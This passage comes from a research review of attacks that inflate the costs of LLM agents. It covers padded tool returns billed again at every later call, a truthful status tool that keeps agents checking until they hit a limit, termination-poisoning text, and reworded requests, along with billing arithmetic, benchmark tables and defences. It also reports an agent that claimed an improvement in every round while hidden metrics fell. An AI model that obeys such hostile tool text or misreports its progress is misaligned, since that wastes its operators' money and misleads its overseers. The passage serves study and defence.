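It also stopped many agents from finishing. With GLM-5, the number of completed tasks fell from 46 (92%) to 24 (48%). The agents had twice their normal allowance, but they spent it on the skill's extra checks and ran out before finishing the user's work. The test doesn't show how many tasks would have failed with the original skill and the same allowance. Some may have, because some runs with that skill are much longer than average.

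Setting such a cap requires knowing how much a harmless version of the skill would use. Zheng and Chen could calculate this because they had run each original skill three times. Someone who installs a malicious skill from a marketplace has usually never run a harmless version and would have to guess the budget from similar tasks.

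## Returned text that is billed again at every later call

The withheld-answer scheme is expensive mainly because the model has to write so much. A tool can also increase the bill with text the model only reads, because the host resends that text with every later call. Zhang and colleagues call such text persistent billable state.

They study the earlier case of an attacker who controls the answers of an approved remote service while its address and metadata stay the same. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the host's settings or the results of anyone else's tools, and has no access to the victim's account with the model provider.

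Suppose the user asks for a report on a data breach and the agent calls the approved document search. The search returns a plausible page with a lot of extra text and a note that more matches follow on page 2. The agent asks for page 2, and the host sends the model both pages. If page 2 mentions a page 3 and the agent requests it, the host sends all three.

### How the input adds up

Let P be the number of input tokens in the first model call and T the average length of a return message. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T and the third P + 2T. Over N calls, the total is

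N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which the host also resends. The second term grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it.

If the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each tool return adds 1,000, the model reads 290,000 input tokens over 20 calls, with 100,000 from the initial input and 190,000 from returned text. Over 40 calls, it reads 980,000, with 200,000 from the initial input and 780,000 from returned text. The tool has sent 39,000 tokens by the 40th call, and the model has read each of them 20 times on average.

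A legitimate tool's returns add up in the same way, since the agent needs its earlier results to continue. OpenAI lets an application refer to a stored conversation instead of resending it, but still bills all the earlier input at each call. The quadratic growth continues until the history fills the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, or the host shortens the history.

### What caching changes

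The cached prices mentioned earlier apply when a new request begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, write the cost of one token of tool output as

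w·p + m·r·p,

where p is the input price, w and r are the multipliers for writing and reading, and m is the number of later calls that read the token from the cache. A 1,000-token return that arrives after the first of 20 calls costs 1.4 cents on Fable 5.2, compared with 15 cents without caching.

The next table applies these prices to the whole example, counting input only.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Multiple of first call | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
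|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | 19 | $0.76 | $0.16 |
| 20 | 290,000 | 58 | $2.32 | $0.29 |
| 40 | 980,000 | 196 | $7.84 | $0.63 |

Going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the bill by 3.4 without caching and by 2.1 with it. The number of tokens read from the cache still grows quadratically with the number of calls. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* shows this for a real coding conversation. On Fable 5.2, cached reads are priced so low that their total cost overtakes that of the writes only after nearly 100 calls. At the more common price of a tenth of the normal input rate, this happens after 23 calls.

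The table assumes that every repeated token comes from the cache, which is optimistic. OpenAI does not guarantee that a request will find its cached text, and Anthropic's default copy expires after five minutes without use. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested web research agents on four models and found that the best caching arrangement for each model cut the bill by 41% to 80%. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) studied one developer's coding agent and found that 99.3% of its input came from the cache, which cut the cost by 88.6%.

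### Hostile returns on six model families

Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of hostile tool result. The simplest combines a block of padding with a request for another call. Three others also use padding. One varies its form, one starts small and grows later, and one grows on a fixed schedule with a message that the result is still uncertain. The fifth sends the agent back and forth among three tools on the same server. The last contains a request for long analyses, so it raises output more than input. Five of the six changed only the results, but the version with three tools also changed their descriptions, so it doesn't fit the scenario of unchanged metadata.

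The main set contains 243 runs, some of them benign, on six model families. For each run, the researchers divided all the input by the input of the first call,

Σ p_i / p_1,

where p_i is the number of input tokens in call i. The table gives the median of this factor for benign runs and three kinds of attack. The last column is the highest attack run among the four kinds tested on every family.

| Model | Benign | Constant padding | Small, then larger | Fixed schedule | Highest attack run |
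|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 2,428 | 440 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 302 | 331 | 402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 40 | 113 | 119 | 2,437 |
| Mistral-Large | 24 | 4,337 | 2,394 | 269 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,007 | 1,426 | 5,750 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1 | 834 | 485 | 1,011 | 1,460 |

The attack works only if the agent keeps making calls. With constant padding, all nine Llama runs ended within two turns, and the median factor was slightly below the benign one. Across models and kinds of attack, the average number of turns correlated with the factor at 0.79. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because each call adds a term to the sum, but the number of turns helps explain why the same text cost much more on some models than on others.

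Some of the benign figures are poor baselines. A factor of 1 for Qwen means the agent stopped after one model call, so those runs never put a tool result back into the model's input. The benign runs also used a different user request from the attacks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why 14,293 times comes to $3.40

Only 78 runs (69 attacks and nine benign runs) used models with a list price. Among these, the most expensive attack cost $3.404, and 51 attacks cost more than ten cents. The most expensive benign run cost $0.025. The ratio between the two maximums is about 136, far less than 14,293.

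The main reason is that the factor of 14,293 is the ratio of a whole session to its own first call, and this ratio is well above 1 for any session with several calls. In the worked example, a benign tool would produce a factor of 58 after 20 calls. Mistral-Large's typical benign run had a factor of 24, so the record attack's factor was about 600 times that of an ordinary session on the same model.

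The first calls must also have been very short. If the record run had started with 5,000 tokens, its factor of 14,293 would mean that it read 71 million tokens in total. GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000 tokens, so reading that much would take more than 550 full calls, while the 243 runs averaged about six turns each. The user requests were apparently only 2 to 10 tokens long. With a first call of 100 tokens, the same factor would mean 1.4 million tokens in total. An assistant that read the same 1.4 million tokens but started with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions would have a factor of about 290.

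A dollar figure avoids this problem, but a customer might not have paid exactly $3.40. That figure assumes the full list price for all input, and the saved records don't include the caching policy. Lumer and colleagues found that caching saved 46% to 48% on GPT-4o, though with a longer and more stable prompt. The records also omit the maximum number of turns, so it is unclear how much longer the worst runs could have continued.

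A smaller experiment held the number of calls constant. Agents on two providers completed a four-turn task with either benign or hostile returns, and this time the costs included caching discounts. Constant padding raised the average cost by 25% and 31%, and padding on a fixed schedule raised it by 19% and 24%. Returns that started small cost 12% less than benign ones on one provider and about the same on the other, perhaps because four turns gave them little time to grow. Each figure comes from only five sessions, but these modest increases suggest that most of the damage in the main runs came from agents that kept calling tools.

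### Eight sessions with unchanged metadata

Zhang and colleagues compared honest and hostile returns on the same request with the same tool in just eight GPT-5.5 sessions, separate from the main runs, which did not include this comparison. The agent had to find a document identifier and a summary of an event in a three-page document. It could choose whether to call its one search tool, whose metadata never changed. Some sessions had 400 tokens of padding on the first return, some on every return, and some had none. In the remaining sessions, the host removed the padding before the next model call.

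In all eight sessions, the agent requested the same three pages and found the right answer. When only the first return had padding, each later call contained slightly over 400 extra tokens, even though the later returns were clean. When every return had padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214 over the later calls. The tool had added about 1,200 tokens, but the provider counted 2,430 because earlier padding was counted again at each later call. Removing the padding at the host eliminated the excess.

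This confirms that the text reappears in later calls when the metadata is unchanged, as the formula predicts. It doesn't show that hostile returned text alone would lead GPT-5.5 into a long loop, because the agent made no additional calls. Zhang and colleagues also excluded two of the eight sessions from the token comparison because of unexplained jumps in their input counts, which left one benign session as the reference. The tool ran inside the test program instead of on a remote server, and uneven caching prevented a fair comparison of costs.

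None of these experiments show how common such attacks are. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker already controls an approved service, and they don't estimate how often that happens or what an attacker would gain.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old returns

A host could avoid paying repeatedly for old returns by removing them from the history. To test what this would save and what it would break, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 12 short tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting a list, each with three tool steps. The host kept every return in full, replaced all but the latest with a short marker, or replaced the older ones with brief summaries of their facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so the host didn't pay a model for them. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, through the provider Groq, and on Mistral Small 4.

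In one version of the tasks, each return repeated all the facts so far and added useless material. Keeping every return cost 22% more on Groq and 36% more on Mistral than deleting the older ones, and 21% and 30% more than compressing them into summaries. In the other version, each return held a different fact that the agent needed at the end. With the older returns deleted, the agents solved only 2 of the 12 tasks on each provider. With summaries, they solved 11 on Groq and 10 on Mistral.

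The savings amounted to about a hundredth of a cent per session because the tasks were short. A host can save more in a longer session, but caching limits the benefit, since deleting a return later doesn't refund the charge for first storing it. In the worked example at Fable 5.2 prices, after 20 calls keeping everything would cost about 13% more than deleting, and after 40 calls about 31% more, assuming the initial prompt stays cached throughout. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing old tool results invalidates the cached text, so a host should clear enough at once to justify the cost of caching the rest again.

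Deleting earlier observations from an agent's context does more harm when the agent cannot recover them. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in artificial agent records, removing any single early observation reduced success from 100% to 1% or less. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that hiding coding agents' tool results after ten turns roughly halved the cost in four of five model set-ups. The share of problems solved rose in three set-ups and fell in two, by at most four percentage points. A coding agent can reopen a file, and these agents also kept their own reasoning and their ten most recent results.

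Compression is also harder in realistic work than in the 12 tasks, where the host's code could pick out the necessary facts. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solved and had language models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then succeeded in only 46% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the compressing model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) is more optimistic about performance on long tasks, but notes that a rule found only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. A summarizing model also has to read the hostile text, and its summary could preserve the request for another page.

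Compressing the text that tools return can raise the total cost. Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that shorten command output for Claude Code. The most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but total cost rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes searched again for the removed text or took extra turns, and each extra turn sent the whole history again.

Shorter returns also don't stop an agent from requesting more. If a host compressed every return in the worked example to 50 tokens, the model would still read 239,000 tokens over 40 calls, most of them repeats of the initial prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine compression with four limits that the host applies before each new model call. They rarely found safeguards of this kind in the public MCP server code they audited.

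## A truthful status tool that keeps an agent checking

The tools in the earlier attacks gave agents pointless work, such as reviewing a finished function again or writing out a list of numbers. In *OverServe*, Yu and colleagues made agents repeatedly call a tool that only reports, accurately, whether a background process has finished. The tool's text contains no instruction to call it again. Agents keep calling it because the user's request includes an instruction to confirm that the process is complete before stopping.

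The attack targets the agent's stopping condition, which is the test it uses to decide that its task is finished. If that test depends on something the agent can't control, the agent can finish all its own work and still have a reason to continue.

### Two hundred calls to create a channel

The victim is a company that sells business software with a built-in agent, and the attacker is one of its customers. Customers pay a subscription, so the company pays for any extra model calls. If customers paid for each call, the attacker would only increase their own bill. The attacker submits a third-party MCP tool, which the company reviews and adds to the agent's set, and also writes the request.

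In the main example, the customer asks the agent to create a team channel with an opening message and to confirm that the staff directory has finished synchronising.

1. The agent creates the channel and posts the message, which takes about four calls. It has now done everything that the benchmark checks.
2. It calls the status tool. If the directory is up to date, the tool reports this and the agent stops after five calls in total.
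3. If people are still changing the directory, the tool reports that some updates remain, and the agent calls it again.
4. New updates arrive faster than the directory can process them, so the next report is much the same. The agent keeps checking until it reaches the host's limit.

With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the total rose from five calls to 200, the host's limit, in all three repetitions. The agent created the channel and posted a message every time.

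If the first model call contains 5,000 tokens, as in the earlier billing example, and each check adds 100, then at Claude Fable 5.2 prices the input for 200 calls would cost about $24 without caching and 84 cents with it. The input for five calls would cost 21 cents without caching and 6 cents with it.

### Results for four models

Yu and colleagues tested four main models on selected tasks from several benchmarks, five of which cover business work such as customer support and IT service. The table gives the number of tool calls without and with the attack. An asterisk means the agent reached the execution limit.

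| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron-3-Super | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (the channel task) | 5 → 200* | 5 → 200* | 6 → 201* | 5 → 26 |
| Enterprise-Worlds | 7.5 → 200* | 6 → 22 | 8 → 200* | 6 → 16 |
| WorkBench | 2 → 120* | 2 → 16 | 2 → 120* | 2 → 17 |
| STATE-Bench | 4 → 114 | 5 → 106 | 5 → 107 | 6 → 33 |
| Toolathlon-GYM | 30 → 44* | 29 → 40* | 40 → 65.5* | 28 → 48.5* |
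| Mean factor | 19.3× | 8.1× | 17.8× | 4.1× |

The mean is geometric (the fifth root of the product of the five factors), so extreme results affect it less than they would an ordinary average. The figures are still closer to the researchers' worst results than to a typical run. The researchers chose the tasks, most entries come from a few runs, and for several benchmarks the table uses the largest count recorded under attack.

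For Qwen and DeepSeek, the factors mostly reflect the limit the researchers set. On WorkBench, a task that normally took two calls reached the limit of 120, a factor of 60. On the channel task, Qwen made 40 calls when the limit was 40 turns and 200 when it was 200. A higher limit would presumably have produced a higher factor.

Sonnet 5 often stopped before the limit. In another test, Yu and colleagues gave several models the same tool and request for two file-handling tasks. Sonnet made 9 calls on one task and 12 on the other, while Qwen made 51 on each and usually ran out of turns. But Sonnet doesn't resist consistently. With a different tool and request on the channel task, it made more than nine times its normal number of calls within a 40-turn limit.

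Sonnet also had the largest increase in the study, a factor of 93.88, on AppWorld, a benchmark for coding agents. There the researchers counted requests to the simulated apps instead of tool calls, and these rose from 29 to about 2,720. The agent could interact with AppWorld only 60 times, so it averaged at least 45 requests per interaction. It had probably written code that checked the status in a loop, much as Gemini wrote a script to get through Clawdrain's number lists. If so, most of the extra load fell on the apps' servers, and the model's bill rose by a much smaller factor.

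Yu and colleagues measured tokens in a separate set of 12 attacked runs, with Qwen and Sonnet limited to 40 turns. Total token use rose by a median of 8.7 times. They estimated that the increase was 1.6 times if repeated input was counted only once. The increase in the software company's bill would fall between those figures, depending on its caching.

### Separating the tool, the request and the unfinished process

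To find out what keeps the agent checking, Yu and colleagues changed one part of the channel task at a time. They simulated the directory with two counters, one for the latest version and one for the version the directory had processed so far. The table gives median results for Qwen with a limit of 40 turns.

| Set-up | All calls | Status checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available, no request to confirm | 4 | 0 |
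| Request to confirm, no status tool | 7 | 0 |
| Both, directory already up to date | 5 | 1 |
| Both, ten more updates and then none | 37 | 33 |
| Both, updates continuing | 40 (limit) | 36 |
| Both, tool always reports unfinished work | 40 (limit) | 36 |
| Both, tool checks only the version first seen | 22 | 18 |

The loop needs a request to confirm, a tool that can report the status, and a process that has not finished. Without the request, the agent has no reason to call the tool. If it has the request but no tool, it makes a few extra calls and stops. With both, it still stops after one check if the directory is up to date.

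In the run with ten further updates, the agent stopped normally once the directory caught up, so it had not lost the ability to recognise that it was done. It also checked just as often when the tool reported unfinished work regardless of the facts, so accuracy did not affect its behaviour. Accuracy matters more to anyone reviewing the tool, and most of the scanners Yu and colleagues tried flagged nothing in their status tools.

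When updates continued, the directory could never catch up. A new one arrived every three seconds, and the directory took four seconds to process each one, so the backlog grew at a rate of

1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of an update per second,

or one more unprocessed update every 12 seconds. The ordinary tool compares the processed version with the latest one, which keeps moving ahead.

In the last set-up, the tool instead records the latest version at the time of the first check and reports completion once the directory has processed that version. If *b* updates are outstanding at the first check, the directory needs about 4*b* seconds to process them, however many arrive later. Because the recorded version doesn't change, the agent eventually gets a positive answer and stops.

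This changes what "complete" means, because the tool can now report completion while newer updates are still waiting. Its reply doesn't name the version it checked, so the agent could wrongly tell the user that the whole directory is up to date. The agent still made 18 status checks, calling the tool again as soon as it had read each reply. Pausing between checks would have given it the same answer with fewer calls. Since the attacker writes the tool, a software company can rely on a fixed target only if it builds the status check itself.

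### Other attacks on the stopping decision

An attacker can also mislead the agent about its own progress. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, call this termination poisoning. Text in a web page, tool response or skill leads the agent to believe that its task is incomplete when it isn't. If the agent would normally take *T* steps and takes *T′* under attack, the attack succeeds when

T′ > αT,

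where α is a threshold that the researchers later set at 2.

The researchers wrote ten kinds of misleading text. Some contain invented progress figures or further milestones, while others contain claims of authority, appeals to the effort already spent, or praise and encouragement to continue. Two more change how the task appears to be structured, for example by making each check require another. They tested all ten on eight models with 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools, and ran every combination five times.

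On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps. GPT-4o-mini was the most affected (3.50 times) and GLM-5 the least (1.31 times). Models also differed in which text misled them. Kimi-K2-Thinking took 2.80 times as many steps when the text claimed authority, but slightly fewer than normal when the text told agents to check their checks. Grok-4 took 3.86 times as many steps when told to check its checks.

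Tasks with a clear test of completion were less affected. Claims of authority multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent can check its answer. The pattern is not perfectly consistent. Xu and colleagues list scientific research as an open-ended task that praise should prolong, but praise had one of its weakest effects on science questions.

An automated version of the attack first measures how a particular agent responds to different kinds of pressure, then adapts the text to the agent and task. It raised the average to 3.57 times the normal number of steps, with a maximum of 25 times. It found text that at least doubled the steps in 86.3% of agent-task pairs, but it could make up to 60 attempts per pair and use a record of the agent's actions to improve the text. A real attacker would therefore need a similar agent to practise on.

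The tests used simulated tools, and the researchers counted steps without scoring the answers. Some of the extra steps may therefore have come before the agent had a correct answer, so they were not necessarily wasted.

*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) changes only the user's request, not the tools. A language model rewords the request, keeping its meaning but making the agent take more steps. The platform running the agent pays for the extra steps. OverServe's attacker, who writes the request, could also use this method.

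Li and Wang tested six models on 1,775 examples from 13 datasets. With a limit of 15 tool calls, the rewording added between 1 and 3.3 calls on average, depending on the model. With a limit of 40, it added between 0.9 and 3.6. In a test of two models in four agent frameworks, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. The agents often replaced one tool with another that did a similar job, mostly in the middle and later stages of a task. This suggests that they made mistakes and then had to recover.

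The higher limit barely changed the number of added calls. A reworded request makes the job longer, but it still ends, so a stricter limit would cut few calls in a typical run. In OverServe's channel task, Qwen would not stop by itself, so the limit determined how long it ran.

A third attack, *A2M* (2026), uses the text that an MCP tool supplies to the agent. Yu and colleagues compared it with the others on the channel task and a task of merging text files, using Qwen and Sonnet with a 40-turn limit. The table gives the range of increases in tool calls across the four task-model pairs.

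| Attack | Process finished | Process continuing |
|---|---|---|
| OverServe | 1.25–1.5× | 7–10× |
| LoopTrap | 2–10× | 2.5–10× |
| A2M | 1.25–1.5× | 1.17–1.25× |
| Sponge Tool Attack | 1–1.83× | 1–1.83× |

Only OverServe depends heavily on whether the process is still running. Once the process has finished, OverServe adds about one or two calls, so testing it on an idle system would reveal little. LoopTrap's misleading text can prolong the work whether or not the process has finished.

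The comparison probably understates the other three attacks. Yu and colleagues ran LoopTrap with fixed text, which they had chosen by testing it on Qwen, instead of the version that adapts to each agent. For A2M, they reused one published tool message with a new name and description. They gave the Sponge Tool Attack four rounds to find a rewording, while Li and Wang had used 15. The results are better evidence of how the attacks differ than of which one would cost a company the most.

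### An agent that does as it is told

OverServe's agent is arguably behaving correctly. The customer asked for confirmation that the directory had finished synchronising, and the agent kept checking because it had not. The run looks wasteful partly because the benchmark checks only the channel and the message. If the benchmark had also checked the directory, the agent would have failed the task, and an agent that stopped early and claimed success would have been wrong.

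The objection has some force. OverServe's "original task" differs from the task the customer actually gave, so it is misleading to call every later check work done after completion. An honest administrator with a busy directory could send the same request and run up the same bill. Yu and colleagues also found that an unrelated request raised Qwen's total from four calls to about 25 without the agent ever using the status tool, because it searched its other tools for a payroll feature that didn't exist. A request the agent can't fulfil may be expensive even when nobody intends harm.

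But a request to confirm something doesn't authorize unlimited spending. A human assistant would probably check once or twice, then report that the channel was ready and the directory was still updating. The agent could have done the same at any point after its first status check. The customer's consent doesn't justify the spending either, because in this scenario the software company pays. Allowing for the extra request also barely changes the size of the increase. With the same tool and request, the total is five calls when the directory is up to date and 40 or 200 when it keeps updating.

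Some of the results also do not depend on a malicious customer. On STATE-Bench, Yu and colleagues left the user's request unchanged and used only the tool's metadata to prompt the status checks. The factors in the first table, from 5.5 for Sonnet to 28.5 for Qwen, therefore show what a tool's publisher might achieve alone with metadata written for those tests. When the researchers reused one fixed set of metadata on four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and a newer DeepSeek model, the median number of calls rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.6. The agents called the tool in 16 of 29 runs and passed the task checks in 22, so this version was less reliable and often interfered with the user's task.

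It is less certain that a real process would stay unfinished in this way. In most of the benchmark tests, the researchers' software set the status to finished or unfinished, and in the control experiments they chose how fast the updates arrived. The tool described this simulated system accurately, but they did not measure how often a real staff directory or search index would stay unfinished throughout an agent's run.

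This kind of loop can also arise with trusted tools. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places in 47 projects where an agent could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. Their threat model assumes that tools are honest and that the user can only send ordinary input, which might trigger behaviours including repeated status checks. Most projects had no confirmed fault, but the study supports treating OverServe as partly a problem of missing limits.

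Making agents rely less on outside information would create a different problem. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise its work and judge the result. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them a measure it couldn't see stayed the same or got worse. They recommend a separate evaluator that checks the state of the outside world. By that standard, OverServe's agent is right to check the directory before it reports success.

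An outside check can show whether a condition is true, but not how long the agent should wait for it. The mathematics questions in LoopTrap and the directory in OverServe both have a clear test of completion. An agent can correct a wrong answer by doing more work, but checking the directory's status again does not help it finish.

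## Why the loops arise, with and without an attacker

The agent that kept checking the staff directory had a sensible reason for every check, as did most of the agents in the earlier experiments. This suggests that hostile text exploits something in how agents normally work.

A run ends when the model decides that the task is finished or when the host cuts it off. The number of model calls is therefore

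N = min(S, B),

where S is the number of calls the model would make if left alone and B is the host's limit. A tool's text can raise S but not B. According to the structural explanation, S is easy to raise because of five features that most agents share:

- The model treats descriptions and return messages as guidance and cannot check them.
- It judges each step by whether that step seems sensible.
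- It decides for itself when the task is finished.
- It does not see what the run has cost so far.
- The persistence and obedience that keep it in a loop also make it useful.

If this is right, S should sometimes become very large when nobody is attacking. A rival view is that loops come from flaws in particular models, which better training will remove, and from developers who set B too high or not at all.

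### Text the model cannot check

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* that a tool description both specifies what the tool does and acts as a prompt that shapes what the model does next. To learn what the tool is for, the model must also read any instructions the publisher has put there.

Tool descriptions written in good faith can also mislead a model. In one example, a stock-price tool's description mentions a start and an end but doesn't name the two parameters or give a date format. When a user asks what happened around last March, the model uses a general "period" setting instead and has to read several years of prices. When the description names both parameters, the model requests only the dates it needs.

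Such gaps are common. Hasan and colleagues had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, and 97.1% had at least one defect. About 90% did not state the tool's limitations, and nearly as many gave no proper guidance on when to use it. Descriptions on servers maintained by the companies behind a service were no better than those on servers written by volunteers.

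Return messages can be just as unreliable. For Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, researchers launched 1,470 servers from two public registries and had GPT-4.1 write and run tests of their tools. The servers returned 5,983 results without an error flag, and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described an error. Some of these failures probably came from the test itself, since many popular servers require a login. But the messages often gave no useful guidance. One academic search tool returned a message instructing the agent to retry with "0 or fewer IDs". An agent that trusts this message will try again, even though no retry can meet that condition.

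Models that use third-party tools cannot check the tools' code, but they differ in how readily they obey the tools' text. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of attack on ten models using working MCP tools. In one attack, the tool's return message is written as if it came from the user. In another, the message contains a false error and an instruction to take an unrelated action. These attacks succeeded in 46% and 39% of cases on average, respectively, but in only 0.3% and 1.3% of cases against GPT-5.

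### Sensible steps without progress

An agent that judges each step separately can go wrong even when no tool prompts it to continue. Park and Choi had an agent edit a web page for six rounds to attract more sign-ups, which a simulator outside the agent's reach counted. The agent reported an improvement in every round.

In one run, the count started at 33. It rose to 47 when the agent removed two steps from the sign-up process, to 95 when it wrote a clearer headline and button, and to 104 when it removed a verification step. The agent then added an email box, a testimonial and a line about other satisfied users. All three are standard advice for such pages, but each lowered the count, which ended at 91.

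To find out what would catch these mistakes, Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first accepted the agent's own report. The second used the verdict of a stronger model, which read all the files, the latest change and its own past verdicts. The third used the simulator's count. The table shows averages over three runs of each.

| Who decides | Changes kept, out of six | Kept changes that did no good or did harm | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
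|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% (by definition) | 113 | 113 |

Even with the whole record, the stronger model kept 40% of the useless or harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The same model made no mistakes on a second task, where the agent had to meet five written requirements that anyone could check in the files. Looking beyond the latest step therefore helps only if the record shows what counts as success. This is mildly encouraging for the refinement cycle, because its record does show that the function was finished several calls ago.

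The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulator would reward some changes that a real business might regret, such as dropping email verification. The host also fixed the number of rounds, so the agent never had to choose when to stop. The results show that the agent's assessment of its own progress would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop, but they don't show how long it would have continued.

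Models can also repeat themselves in ordinary technical work. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing faults in cloud systems, lists a failure in which the model repeats the same plan in reply after reply instead of resuming its earlier progress. The paper says this typically follows truncation, when the model loses part of the text it was working with or writing.

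### Letting the model decide when to stop

Xu and colleagues report that most production agents decide when to stop based on the model's reasoning about its context. Most often, they ask the model whether the task is complete. Termination poisoning is possible because the same model has just read the web pages and return messages.

Faults in the host's code can keep an agent looping without any misleading text. Hou and colleagues wrote a program that looks for paths from a model's output back to another model call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. They found 68 potentially endless loops in 47 agent projects, none of which had an effective limit. In 26 of the loops, the model's output determined whether the loop continued, and in 28, a tool's result could trigger a retry. Some loops were in both groups.

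One loop was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for a real answer and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. The history grows by one message each time. The code in a project called LiteRAG keeps prompting the model for a plan until it returns one in the right format. When a plan fails to parse, the code discards the error, so the model may not receive any information about what to correct.

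In both cases, a model that keeps making the same mistake could run up a bill with no third-party tool involved. Hou and colleagues confirmed the faults by reading the code, which shows that the loops are possible but not how often they happen. In January 2026, the developers of the coding agent Cline released a fix for infinite retry loops that had occurred in practice when its own file-editing tool failed repeatedly (Cline, 2026).

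The 47 projects are 0.7% of the 6,549 that Hou and colleagues examined. The true share may be higher, because the program can miss faults. But it also skipped loops that a framework's default limit would stop. This supports part of the rival view. Letting the model decide when to stop is normal practice, and a finite B probably keeps most of those agents from running forever.

### Costs the agent does not see

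An agent can see its earlier calls in the conversation history, but the history doesn't normally show what they cost. The agent also has little idea what its next call will cost. Microsoft measured the returns of 1,312 tools and found that half produced 98 tokens or fewer, while the largest averaged 557,766. At the Claude Fable 5.2 input price used earlier, reading a return of that size would cost $4.46, though it might not fit in the model's context window.

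MCP sets no limit on how much text a tool can return and gives no guidance on length. The server has no information about which model will read its text, so a publisher cannot tailor the length to that model. Of the tools measured, 104 would fill a 128,000-token context window within ten calls. Microsoft recommends that publishers state how many tokens a call is likely to return, which would at least let a host warn the agent beforehand.

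It is less clear that agents loop because they can't see their total cost, since none of these studies showed an agent its running cost and tested whether it stopped sooner. Hosts commonly leave that figure out of the context, but they could easily add it. Even then, the agent would need some idea of how much the task is worth to the user.

### Better descriptions and longer runs

If persistence makes agents useful, improving a tool's description might raise both the success rate and the number of steps. To test this, Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite defective descriptions to include the tool's purpose, usage guidance, limitations, parameter explanations and examples. They then ran four models on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. The table compares results with the original and fuller descriptions.

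| Model | Tasks solved | Average steps | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 | +54% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 | +81% |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 | +102% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 | −26% |

The median improvement was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. For the three models with a breakdown by task, between 41% and 55% of the tasks that took more steps also met more of the benchmark's requirements. But success fell in four of the 24 pairings of model and subject area, including a nine-point drop for GLM-4.5 on web search.

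The 67% figure is less secure than it looks. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the results with the original descriptions from an earlier study by other researchers, so differences in software or model version may account for some of the increase. They ran both conditions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, and that model solved more tasks in fewer steps. (The breakdown complicates this, since it reports that 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks took more steps. For the average still to fall by 2.5, the remaining tasks would have to be at least 12 steps shorter on average.)

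Other evidence suggests that clearer text can save work. Microsoft cites a report from Anthropic that completion time improved by 40% after an agent tested defective tools and rewrote their descriptions. Most likely, a description can shorten a run by preventing mistakes and lengthen it by pointing out more things to do. A publisher who wants longer runs can therefore write descriptions that resemble good documentation.

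Models will also do pointless work when asked. *NaturalSloth*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, shows that ordinary-sounding requests for impractical, meaningless tasks can trigger excessively long output. Earlier attacks often used strange strings of characters to delay the end of a response, but Chen and colleagues found that such strings were often unnecessary.

Making an agent more suspicious can also make it complete fewer tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added a detector called MCIP to the agents in their benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 49%. For GPT-5, the attack success rate fell by only four points, while the completion rate fell by 14. A better detector might block fewer legitimate calls, but it would still have to distinguish the useful instructions that tools send from the useless ones.

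### Reasonable tools that interfere with each other

Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable by themselves make an agent less effective when combined. The agent may need more steps or tokens, recover badly from errors, or fail.

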